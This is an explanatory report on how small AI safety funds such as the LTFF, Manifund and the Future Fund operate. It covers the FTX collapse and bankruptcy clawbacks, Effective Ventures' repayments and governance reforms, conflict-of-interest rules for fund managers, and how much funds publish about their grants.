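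The reaction to Expo's article shows the risk of judging too quickly. Six hours after it appeared, CEA's head of communications, writing in a personal capacity, called the news "absolutely horrifying" if true and demanded a full explanation. By that evening he was speculating about why the institute had not replied and whether it might have done something worse. He apologised for his haste after the institute published its full account five days later. Another participant in the forum discussion of that account argued that the institute's first statement had been very defensive and that public criticism had improved the final one. The critics had good reason to ask about the letter, which Expo had published, but no evidence for their guesses about the institute's motives.

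A fund with doubts about an applicant can sometimes restrict the grant instead of refusing it. If the applicant may keep poor accounts, the fund can pay monthly and ask for receipts. If it is concerned about how the applicant treats junior colleagues, it might pay for solo research but not for a team.

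## What did the collapse of FTX change?

Small funds mostly check the people they pay, but the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed that they also need to know where their own money comes from. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to AI safety and related causes and was later convicted of fraud.

### How the Future Fund gave money

FTX's charitable foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund offered regrantors budgets to spend within about six months and paid them according to the number and quality of their grants (*Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, 2022). The fund's staff checked each grant they chose mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal fit with the foundation's charitable purposes. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names.

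The staff usually approved a regrantor's choice within 72 hours. In one case they took less than 24 hours, so that a law student could turn down a law firm's offer and work on biosecurity instead. The LTFF's median was 29 days, but that included its managers' evaluation, whereas regrantors finished theirs before the 72 hours began.

By the end of June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. Regrantors had chosen 168, worth about $31 million, though more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. Nearly half of the grants were below $50,000, and together they totaled only about $2 million.

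The staff liked regranting. They thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors. They thought it was too early to judge the new projects and planned a more systematic review for October.

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and expected many promised grants to go unpaid. The fund failed because of its donor, so its failure is not much evidence against quick grants or regranting.

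### How can a bankruptcy estate take back a gift?

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate gathers what the company still owns and divides it among the company's creditors. The estate can also undo some payments the company made before it failed. Without this power, a failing company could give its money away and leave its creditors with nothing.

Suppose a company gave an AI safety fund $100,000 on 1 March 2024 and files for bankruptcy on 1 November 2025. Under *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548* of the US Code, the bankruptcy estate can reclaim gifts made in the two years before the filing, which here means since 1 November 2023. It can do so if the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent at the time, among other grounds. A donor normally gets nothing of financial value from a charity, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the company was already insolvent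 when it made the gift.

The estate does not have to show that the fund did anything wrong, and it may also bring claims against the researcher. The fund may therefore owe $100,000 when it has only $60,000 left. A gift made on 1 June 2023 would be too old for this rule, though some state laws cover older gifts. The estate generally has two years to bring its claims, in this case until November 2027.

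The law gives more protection to gifts from individuals to charities. If a person had given the $100,000 to a charity, and it was no more than 15% of the donor's gross income that year or was consistent with their usual giving, the estate would have to prove that the donor meant to cheat creditors, not just that the donor was insolvent. This protection does not cover gifts from companies or gifts made directly to researchers.

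A separate rule covers the last 90 days before bankruptcy, to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that FTX's estate would probably ask grantees to return grants from this period. One reader's lawyers thought such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, because the estate could cheaply send demand letters even if its legal claims were weak.

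Grantees could return money through a voluntary process that FTX's estate set up in December 2022, but *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned them to get a written release in exchange, or they might have to pay twice. Grantees still waiting for promised money could file a claim as creditors if they had a binding agreement, but they would be competing with FTX's customers for whatever was left. Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans.

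The estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025). Grantees who had not been sued and had not agreed to extend the deadline should now be safe under US law. One grantee in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit there to run out, but was not very worried because the grant was small.

### What Effective Ventures repaid

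The LTFF was exposed to FTX through its legal home, Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that sponsored about a dozen projects. (Both charities used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name that one of their projects kept.) The projects included EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy. Longview received $15 million from the Future Fund.

In December 2023, *EV updates* announced that Effective Ventures' British and American charities had paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money came from FTX's donations and from donors who had agreed to help pay the settlement, so other donations were not used. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

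Some recipients repaid only part of their FTX money. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of it through an intermediary and had directed it to other charities in May 2022. The estate asked GiveWell and the intermediary to return half each, minus legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, so the charities did not have to repay their grants.

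Effective Ventures had also relied on money it never received. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, called this a clear mistake. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) explained that some projects had spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid, so they were using funds that nobody had allocated to them. The charities later set rules on when projects could spend money and how much they had to keep in reserve.

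The Charity Commission, the UK regulator, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set FTX's money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before dealing with money that might be the proceeds of crime.

The Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before. The charity had not regularly reviewed or followed its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Two trustees also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission thought it was unclear at times which organisation they were acting for, but found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests or that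 any conflict of interest over FTX's grants had gone unmanaged.

### Did funders become stricter?

Funders did tighten some of their rules after November 2022, but not always because of FTX.

| Change | Who reported it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures checks the background of donors above $50,000 | Robinson, October 2024 | FTX |
| Effective Ventures' British trustees disclose possible conflicts when they join | Charity Commission, May 2024 | Not the collapse, since the rule began in October 2022 |
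| Effective Ventures hires chief executives and a full-time legal team | Robinson, October 2024 | Weaknesses that the collapse exposed |
| The Future of Life Institute asks more about unfamiliar applicants | The institute, 2023 | Nya Dagbladet |
| The LTFF puts about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold | The LTFF, 2023 | Shortage of money |
| The LTFF drops grants its parent charity would find difficult | Parikh's recollection, 2026 | Legal risk |

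The case for a link to FTX is clearest for donor checks. Effective Ventures already had a donor policy before the collapse, but Robinson did not know how much effort had gone into following it. The new policy covers everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000 to the charities or any of their projects. Staff also keep a list of people whose money they will not accept, and they give more weight to a donor's character even when there is no evidence of a crime.

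By October 2024, these checks had led at least one project not to ask somebody for money, but they had not yet led Effective Ventures to return a donation.

Robinson advised other organisations not to copy the $50,000 threshold without considering their own needs. A $50,000 gift was less than 0.1% of what Effective Ventures received in 2023, but it would be 5% of the roughly $1 million that the Transformative AI Fund started with. With the same threshold, a fund that small could raise its whole budget from 21 donors giving just under $50,000 each, without checking any of them.

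The evidence that the collapse of FTX made checks on grantees stricter is weak. The LTFF's holds in 2023 came from a shortage of money, not closer investigation of applicants, and its parent charity had been legally cautious since at least 2017.

Effective Ventures' reforms also did not bind funders that were part of other legal entities. Some of those funders, including Manifund and Lightcone Commons, make grants quickly and delegate decisions, as the Future Fund did. Lightcone Commons' ban on funders who break their promises gives a solvent donor a reason to pay on time, but would not help a researcher whose donor had gone bankrupt.

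*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) looked for changes that could help across the wider movement. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, and around a dozen others contributed. The recommendations are evidence of what people wanted in 2023, not of what any fund later did.

### Could a funder have seen it coming?

Robinson doubts that even the new checks would have caught FTX. Effective Ventures uses a commercial database that relies mainly on legal investigations and reports of past misconduct, so it can easily miss a fraudster who has not been caught. Robinson thinks a charity would have needed at least an expert financial audit to detect the fraud. A small fund could not order an audit of a donor's company, and a donor with something to hide would have refused one.

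Others thought there had been enough warnings. In the discussion of the Future Fund's resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan wrote that many of the early staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left at the same time after about six months. According to Vaughan, they had complained of extreme risks, poor safeguards on moving money, and a failure to separate investors' money from the firm's own. Vaughan believed that leading effective altruists, including some at the Future Fund, had heard about this, but did not accuse the fund's staff of knowing about fraud.

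Former employees disagreed about the details. One said that there was no elaborate conspiracy and that Vaughan's summary was inaccurate, particularly about how the dispute over the firm's ownership ended. Another thought the fraud was entirely in character for Bankman-Fried, who they said had consistently disregarded legal safeguards. But this person had liked him at first and had noticed no warning signs, even while working with him for a month or two. All these accounts date from after the collapse, when it was easier to see which complaints mattered.

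Effective Ventures paid a law firm, Mintz, to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. This finding does not show whether anyone had ignored other warnings about Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures has not published the details, because doing so could expose people who spoke in confidence and weaken its legal position. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000, enough for about 17 grants of the LTFF's average size.

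Both sides may be right, because a charity can protect itself from a fraud without detecting it. Early complaints about Alameda would not have proved that FTX was misusing customers' money years later, but they would have been a good reason to depend less on Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures could have waited to receive promised money before spending it, built up more reserves, and kept its trustees out of senior roles at the donor's foundation. Those precautions would have been sensible even with an honest donor, whose company could still go bankrupt.

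### The trustees and the break-up

Before FTX collapsed, neither of the Effective Ventures charities had a chief executive. Volunteer trustees made the main decisions for projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered only the British work. Within about two months of the collapse, both charities had appointed interim chief executives. They also agreed on clearer terms for how their two boards would work together while staying independent.

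By October 2024, every trustee on both boards had been replaced. The reasons included burnout, disagreements and, in one case, an allegation of misconduct unrelated to FTX. The boards now look harder for experience in running organisations. Robinson thinks effective altruist groups undervalue such experience, especially in law and finance. One reader who had worked through Effective Ventures' past problems was less sure, because they had found that outside experts did worse than insiders about as often as they did better.

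Later documents support parts of Robinson's account. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements*, signed in January 2026, says that every board meeting opens with a request to declare conflicts of interest and that new trustees receive training on them. Robinson had worried in 2024 that trustees might even be withdrawing from too many decisions.

According to the same accounts, the British charity must hold at least six months' operating costs in reserve, though this rule may be older than the collapse. In June 2025 the charity held about twelve months' worth, but most of that money was restricted to particular purposes, and its free reserves were only £62,563. The charity could therefore meet its reserve rule and still struggle to pay an unexpected claim.

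The largest change was the British trustees' decision in November 2023 to break up Effective Ventures. If one of its projects accepted money from a bad source, all the others could be drawn into the legal action. The projects also disagreed about how much risk to take and how openly to speak, and most of them wanted to leave. Robinson expected independence to be harder for the smaller projects, which would have to run their own finances and legal work.

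Two research groups left the British charity, the Centre for the Governance of AI in November 2024 and Forethought in February 2025. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours followed in March. EA Funds prepared to leave by merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism instead of setting up alone. Its funds are therefore no longer exposed to the risks of a dozen separate projects, but they still belong to the same organisation as a large events programme and an online forum.

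## How are conflicts of interest handled when funders and grantees know each other?

Someone who can judge a proposal on AI alignment has often worked, trained or shared a house with the applicant. Many of Manifund's 2025 regrantors had received grants from earlier regrantors, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. A fund could avoid most of these ties by choosing evaluators from outside the field, but those evaluators would know much less about the work.

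Some ties are financial. Manifund reports that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. If one of them considers funding a group that tests their employer's models, the group's findings may affect the regrantor's pay and the value of their shares. Manifund now asks these regrantors to put some of their own money into their budgets, which gives them a reason to spend carefully but doesn't remove their financial tie to their employer.

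Employment can create a conflict even when the manager does not work for the applicant. For example, a manager who is building a forecasting platform might have to judge another platform competing for the same users. Friendships, romances and shared homes are harder to define, and most of the debate over conflict rules has been about them.

Funders also fund each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, $513,500 for Lightcone Infrastructure and $90,000 for Manifund. Together these grants make up nearly 9% of the $19 million the round recommended, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone and belonged to the team behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Two years later, that fund and Tallinn both joined the first round of Lightcone Commons,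 which charges its funders fees. These ties matter even if everyone behaves properly, because people who depend on each other's money have a reason not to criticise each other's choices.

Knowing a funder can also count against an applicant. Habryka once told his colleagues at the LTFF about a personal conflict with someone they were considering.

### How the LTFF's rules changed

In 2019 the LTFF had no precise definition of a conflict of interest. Habryka explained that a manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in the spreadsheet of applications. The other managers then decided whether the manager with the possible conflict should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with that manager's own opinion. Any manager could also veto any grant.

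If a conflicted manager's vote had affected the decision, the fund described the conflict when it published the grant. Sometimes a second manager added a more neutral assessment. In one case, a manager met and began dating a potential grantee after the votes were final. Habryka did not think this had influenced the grant, but the case shows that checking only before a vote can miss conflicts that arise later.

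Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020) proposed written rules. EA Funds later adopted a different set for internal use, which it still called a beta version. The table compares the two sets' rules on personal ties.

| Tie to the applicant | 2019 practice | 2020 draft | Later EA Funds policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Expected to withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw, and colleagues vote where the manager cannot see |
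| Former partner | Expected to withdraw | Withdraw for a year after the relationship ends, then may vote if the fund discloses it | Withdraw if the tie could seriously bias the manager |
| Housemate | Fund seeks extra outside opinions | May vote if the fund discloses it | Withdraw |
| Close friend | Usually votes, with a note in the write-up | May vote after disclosing it | Withdraw |
| Former colleague | Usually votes, with a note in the write-up | May vote after disclosing a major collaboration | Withdraw if the working relationship is close |

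CEA was drafting separate conflict-of-interest rules for employment and financial ties. The draft rules would bar managers from proposing grants to their own organisation. That would include any employer from the past twelve months, any organisation where they sat on the board or had a substantial financial interest, and any that employed their partner or a close relative.

Under the 2020 draft, most managers with a conflict of interest could vote, but donors would be told about the tie. Under the later policy, these managers should withdraw by default, but the fund does not have to disclose either the conflict or the withdrawal. This makes a grant less likely to depend on a friend's vote, but a donor who suspects favouritism has no way to check.

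### What does a fund lose when a manager withdraws?

Habryka resisted broad recusal because usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The LTFF could not spend more than about an hour of the whole team's time on each grant. If the knowledgeable manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or approve it because they trusted that manager, even though their votes would appear independent.

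Habryka also thought recusal would penalise managers for useful relationships, because a manager who spent months helping a new organisation would learn a great deal about it but have no vote when it needed money. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked closely with people who went on to start a policy research centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

Several readers replied that a manager could withdraw from the vote and still tell colleagues what they knew. In Habryka's experience, managers who withdrew generally stopped arguing for the grant, and their busy part-time colleagues did not manage to get the information from them. The later policy is meant to solve this by treating the conflicted manager as a referee. A manager who is a close friend of an applicant can read a version of the application and send comments to the investigator, but does not see colleagues' evaluation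 or vote.

This takes more of the investigator's time, but it seems worthwhile when somebody else can follow the argument. The friend has to give reasons, and the investigator can check some of them. The effect of a friendship also depends on how the fund combines scores. Suppose friendship adds one point to one manager's score on the scale from −5 to +5. If three managers score independently, their average rises by a third of a point. If the friend writes the main evaluation and the other two follow it, the average could rise by a full point.

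A colleague's veto can stop a manager from favouring a friend, but only if the colleague knows enough to object. It does not help an applicant whom a manager dislikes. The 2020 draft would not have helped such an applicant much either, because the fund did not publish rejections and Habryka did not plan to write conflict statements for them. He regretted that this left many decisions without accountability.

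### Disclosure and privacy

Publishing a relationship between a fund manager and an applicant tells donors about the private lives of both. Under the 2020 draft, a relationship could count as substantial if it had lasted more than two weeks. Some readers objected that publication might deter applicants or pressure them to reveal a past relationship to get funding. One suggested letting applicants request that a particular manager withdraw, which would make publication unnecessary. Habryka said applicants would see the write-up before publication and could ask for a new vote without that manager.

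Others disliked the draft's explicit references to sex and drugs, which they thought would put off conservative donors. Habryka defended the references, saying that more than half of the conflicts of interest he had seen lead to abuses of power, in this community and elsewhere, had come from romantic relationships. He said the organisations' vaguer policies had not dealt with these conflicts. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason for the rules to name such relationships, whether or not the fund publishes each case.

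Habryka suggested treating conflicts of interest between housemates differently in homes of more than about seven people, because he had lived in houses with 18 or more people and hardly knew some of them.

A confidential outside reviewer could avoid some of these problems. One reader described the Australian public service, where officials report any real or apparent conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a private record. The manager might ask for another opinion, make the official withdraw or let them carry on. Habryka worried that a board with even less time than the fund would slow decisions and leave nobody clearly responsible. One person answering an email about each conflict would cause much less delay, and the later policy gives roughly this job to the fund's chair. The chair's own conflicts go to the director of EA Funds.

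If a manager's withdrawal would leave nobody able to judge a proposal, under the later policy managers should consider sending it to another good funder. Sometimes there isn't one, as in the policy's example of a technical researcher whose housemate is the only manager who understands the subject, when other suitable grantmakers are too busy. The chair and director would discuss the conflict, perhaps consult the trustees, and might then make the grant anyway. EA Funds preferred a conflicted evaluation to none, or to a significantly worse one.

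### What other funders do

Large foundations can more easily assign a grant to another staff member when someone has a conflict. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest*, staff with a conflict do not work on the grant unless the president asks them to. Directors with a conflict stay out of all discussions, even informal ones, unless the president or another director asks them a question. Open Philanthropy recognised that its grant investigators were often close to the people they funded, and required them to disclose certain relationships and go through an extra layer of review.

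The SFF relies on having several Recommenders to manage conflicts of interest. According to one participant's account, Recommenders declare their conflicts before the first meeting and then vote on how to treat them. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but cannot join the discussion or recommend money for that project. A recusal hurts the applicant less than it would at a pooled fund, because one other enthusiastic Recommender may be enough to get the project funded. The Recommenders also change from round to round, so an applicant cannot rely on a friend being there next time.

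Outsiders cannot easily check whether the rule works. Only six of the twelve Recommenders in 2024 agreed to publish their names. One was Scott Alexander, whose ACX Grants had earlier funded Manifold, the company of Manifund's founder, Austin Chen. Alexander may well have withdrawn from the decision on Manifund's $90,000, but the SFF published only the total from each group of Recommenders, so readers can't tell. The SFF did let Recommenders mark grants they opposed, and two of them marked the grant to the Charter Cities Institute, the only one marked on the list.

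Almost every SFF applicant needs a quick speculation grant before a full evaluation. Under the SFF's 2026 rules, the people who approve these grants may stay anonymous, so a rejected applicant may not know whether a rival made the decision.

Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons for each grant, and it can veto grants. On one version of its site, Manifund lets regrantors fund their own projects and promises to examine those grants more closely. On another, it allows such grants only in certain circumstances and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries. The stricter wording is better because a person's opinion of their own project is weak evidence for it, and anyone else with a budget could fund it instead.

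Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, disclosed his potential conflicts of interest when he made a grant as a regrantor on Manifund. The grant paid part of the cost of an impact analysis and left room for other donors. Kidd listed his post at MATS, a board seat, several advisory roles and the office where he often worked. He added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of projects he had funded. He also asked the grantee to publish the main results so that other people could spot mistakes. Readers can consider these disclosures when judging the grant, although Kidd still made the decision.

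### The LTFF chair who also worked at Open Philanthropy

Asya Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair of the LTFF. Max Daniel, the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh on running EA Funds.

Open Philanthropy paid EA Funds' entire operating budget, roughly $700,000 a year, and provided a substantial part of the money the two funds gave away. Bergal and Daniel volunteered for the funds, so they were not collecting two salaries. But a manager who wanted to fund something Open Philanthropy disliked would have been disagreeing with the chair's employer and the fund's largest supporter. An applicant rejected by one funder was also less likely to get an independent opinion from the other.

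After the FTX Future Fund closed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted EA Funds to be more clearly independent, and Open Philanthropy's staff proposed ways to do it. Parikh announced the changes in *EA Funds organisational update* in 2023. The two chairs would step down, and Parikh would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a matching offer, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months.

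The separation was incomplete. Open Philanthropy's employees could still be ordinary fund managers, and Parikh did not firmly rule out another shared chair. Two-thirds of the money raised through the match would come from Open Philanthropy, on condition that the funds kept working in broadly the same way. But donors could now affect how much it contributed. Open Philanthropy excluded very large donors from the match because it did not want the funds to depend on another large donor instead.

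The LTFF had used its full match by 21 December 2023, about four months after the announcement. This required $1.75 million from other donors, more than twice the $720,000 Parikh had expected in six months, though the generous match may have attracted some of them. The EA Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its match by then.

Parikh expected the chairs to be hard to replace. They had also passed useful information between the funders through their double role. Bergal said that reading the LTFF's applications had shown her what people wanted to work on, and had led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to move faster and investigate some areas sooner. The two organisations could still exchange information after the separation, but would have to do so deliberately.

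### Where should the LTFF's last money go?

The LTFF's managers had about $3.7 million left when they closed the fund. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. One of the managers, Habryka, also ran Lightcone Commons, the platform that would distribute much of the money.

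Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Habryka had expected roughly $2 million from the LTFF, on which the fees would have been about $100,000.

A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the more important conflict of interest was over who gets the grants. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which the commenter thought was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. If personal ties sent just a tenth of $2 million to weaker projects, that would be $200,000, twice the value of the waived fees. Even with the waiver, Lightcone also gained a larger first round for its new platform.

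Parikh argued that donors had trusted these managers, so the managers should help decide how to spend the remaining money. Sending it all to strangers would have removed the conflict of interest, but also the judgement that donors had chosen. The Transformative AI Fund was not a neutral alternative either, because Parikh planned to advise it.

Lowe Lundin, the head of that fund, was to make recommendations on the LTFF's share, but the old managers kept the final decision. They could have reduced the remaining conflict by giving Lundin a veto over grants to their friends and colleagues, or by publishing those ties alongside the grants. Parikh did not say whether Habryka had stayed out of the decision to use his platform.

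### Does it help to know a fund manager?

The former LTFF manager who wanted the fund to recruit beyond its usual circle left after the FTX collapse because of other work, then chose not to return. They had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. This criticism has some force because the fund later relied on one main evaluator, whose colleagues challenged judgements about friends' applications less than when the managers discussed applications together.

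Donors were already worried about this in 2019, when Habryka noticed that people called a grant risky if the fund's managers knew the recipient and outsiders could not easily judge the reasons for it. For example, critics described one grant to an individual as the fund giving money to its friends. Hardly anyone complained about a grant to make scientific studies more reproducible, because anyone could follow the argument for it and the managers had nothing to gain. Yet Habryka thought it was among the fund's biggest gambles, because its benefits for the long-term future were remote. Another participant in the discussion worried more about unconscious bias than deliberate favouritism.

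Habryka accepted that donors had reason to worry about abuse, but he thought a fund using only methods with little risk of abuse would miss many of its best grants, because good grantmaking depends on judging people. Someone who has worked with an applicant for a year may have seen whether they admit mistakes and work well alone. His remedy was to publish long explanations of the grants so that readers could challenge them.

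Personal knowledge is most useful when it comes from what the manager has seen the applicant do. A colleague can check a claim like "She finished two difficult projects on time" but not "I like her and she seems brilliant." Knowing one applicant well also does not show that they are better than someone nobody at the fund has met. The LTFF's open application form was partly meant to let people apply without an introduction, and Parikh wanted the Transformative AI Fund to preserve this.

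No small AI safety fund appears to have published separate acceptance rates or results for applicants its managers knew. Readers can't work these figures out from the write-ups, which cover only successful applications and do not always mention ties. Even a large difference in acceptance rates would be hard to interpret. If a fund accepted 50% of the applicants its managers knew and 25% of the others, the managers might be favouring friends, or they might know many of the best people in the field.

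A better test would compare grants that the fund only just approved. If those to friends later did worse than those to strangers, the fund probably held friends to a lower standard. This test would need many grants, because if one grant in 25 succeeds, 100 grants to friends would produce only about four successes, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Reviewers could instead grade the quality of every grantee's work without knowing who was connected to the fund.

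A fund could start collecting the data by asking managers to record, before they score each proposal, whether they know the applicant. At one minute per application, this would have taken the LTFF about 15 hours in 2023. A fund could then publish the totals without naming anyone.

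## How much do small funders publish about their grants?

Outsiders can look for favouritism or waste only in what a fund publishes. The LTFF published very little in its first year and a half, then long explanations of its grants, then mostly a database with one line per grant. It resumed longer reports in 2023, when it needed more money from the public.

### From silence to long reports

EA Funds opened in February 2017. By July 2018 its website showed one LTFF grant, of about $14,000, and the fund held more than $1 million. Nick Beckstead managed the LTFF alone while working at Open Philanthropy. He expected to make grants about once a year and had no time to vet small new projects, although, according to the fund's page for donors, it tended to support newer organisations.

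Donors kept asking for news. CEA staff promised one update before July and another within a couple of weeks, but neither came on time. A critic then urged people to stop donating until CEA published a better plan or found more managers. Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would spend the whole balance, and agreed that somebody with more time would probably be a better manager.

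A new team was publishing reports by November 2018. Its report on the following round, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), covers 21 grants worth $875,150. The manager who most favoured a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. Some explanations were two sentences long, but Habryka's were much longer because he wanted to give his real reasons and biggest doubts, even when another argument would have been easier to defend.

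The report also lists two grants that the managers recommended but CEA did not pay. One grant, $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. CEA later decided that a revised version was outside the fund's usual scope. Private donors paid for both projects.

One reader found the report more informative than a typical GiveWell report, but worried that Habryka now had to defend 14 write-ups against sometimes rude comments, which would discourage anyone from writing more. Habryka was happy with the discussion overall. But in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), he apologised for giving shorter explanations. The pandemic had upset his plans, and he had decided to spend less time on the fund.

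### What a write-up adds to a database entry

In 2019 the LTFF gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was studying how to limit an AI system's side effects (impact measurement). Habryka thought such research "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the problems he considered most important. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how Turner had read mathematics textbooks, published ideas early and asked for criticism, and because researchers he trusted liked the work. Without their support he would have recommended less money or none.

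A database entry is much shorter. Longterm Wiki's *Conducting postdoctoral research at Harvard on the psychology of EA/long-termism* (2026) reproduces one for Lucius Caviola's grant from the same round. It gives his name, the fund, the date, the amount ($50,000) and a project description identical to the page's title. The 2019 report had only three sentences on Caviola, but donors could learn from them that a sister fund was sharing the cost.

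Readers of Turner's write-up could argue with Habryka or check years later whether his doubts were justified, but Caviola's entry doesn't give them enough to do either. The database does make it much easier to calculate totals, which a donor using the old reports could only do by copying out each grant. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across its four funds, and anyone can filter them by fund, date, recipient or size and download the whole list.

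Write-ups also reveal personal ties. Alex Zhu, who recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan in 2019, mentioned that they had founded a software company together. Two years later, the LTFF noted that Evan Hubinger had stayed out of the vote on a researcher he was mentoring for about an hour a week. Donors could not have learned about either tie from a list of names, projects and amounts.

Other funders and applicants can learn from the reasoning too. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave explained when he would pay for things that free up a junior safety researcher's time, such as a cleaner. He would gladly pay $50 for an extra hour of work, would slightly favour paying $100 and would lean against paying $200. Two years later, Habryka said he usually set stipends about 30% below industry pay. Applicants could use that rule to decide how much to ask for, and other funders could adopt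 it or object to it.

### Why the LTFF chose to publish less

In November 2021, Bergal and a colleague announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021) that EA Funds would no longer require grantees to accept a public report. They wrote that choosing privacy would very rarely reduce an individual's or new organisation's chance of getting a grant, but might slightly reduce an established organisation's chance. If fund managers did not want to use EA Funds' money for a private grant, they might ask to send the application to private donors or another large funder.

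Several people had told the fund they were not applying because of the reports. Bergal sympathised with applicants who worried about future jobs, or who wanted money for mental health support and did not want everybody to know. She hoped the LTFF would become a standard place for individuals to ask for money, which it couldn't be if publicity kept some of them away.

Anonymous write-ups sometimes included details that could identify the grantee. One from 2021 named a doctoral student's university and supervisor, and said he might spend the money on meal replacements and a cleaning service. Bergal later acknowledged that the fund's anonymous reports had contained more detail than people liked.

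Publicity can also damage the work itself. Zhang evaluated a $71,000 grant for a consultant to study how the United States regulates prediction markets. Zhang thought a connection with effective altruism had helped slightly in 2022 but had become a moderate liability by 2023. The consultant still saw it as an advantage. Publicly describing research on weaknesses in biological security might help someone exploit them.

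EA Funds replaced the regular reports with the database partly because managers had little time to write them and the reports came out late. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) describes this as a choice between "contributing to the epistemic commons", meaning what the community knows, and "making more (good) grants". Bergal preferred more grants. She had hoped managers would still publish explanations on their own, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her encouragement.

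A rough calculation supports her concern about time. If each write-up took two hours, writing up the 263 grants the LTFF made in the year to March 2023 would have taken 526 hours, more than a quarter of the managers' estimated 1,872 hours a year. In that time, they could have evaluated another 263 applications at two hours each.

A fund could explain a random sample of its grants instead of all of them. Writing up 20 grants at three hours each would take 60 hours, about 3% of the managers' time. Choosing the 20 at random would give donors a fairer picture than choosing the most interesting ones. When the LTFF published selected write-ups in 2024, Zhang warned that they were probably unrepresentative of the average grant and certainly unrepresentative of the marginal one.

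Writing less also changed how the managers worked. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", mainly because its managers no longer discussed grants much. Managers have more reason to find the weak points beforehand if they expect to publish an explanation than if they write a single line for a database.

The LTFF resumed publishing reports when it began to separate from Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of its money in 2022. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 16 months of grants, describing some at length and others in a line. By then the fund had made three further grants to Turner, and Habryka noted that only the first of them had a published explanation. A reader who worked on health care in Uganda said the new report made AI safety funding seem less like a black box. Bergal expected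 the fund to publish more reports as it did more of its own fundraising.

### What donors asked

The 2021 announcement started an argument that continued for years. Devon Fritz objected that donors would no longer know what kinds of work they were supporting. Fritz doubted, for example, that paying for individuals' mental health support was a good way to improve the long-term future, and would give less to a fund that did it. Other donors might give more, but if the grants were secret, neither group could properly decide how much to give.

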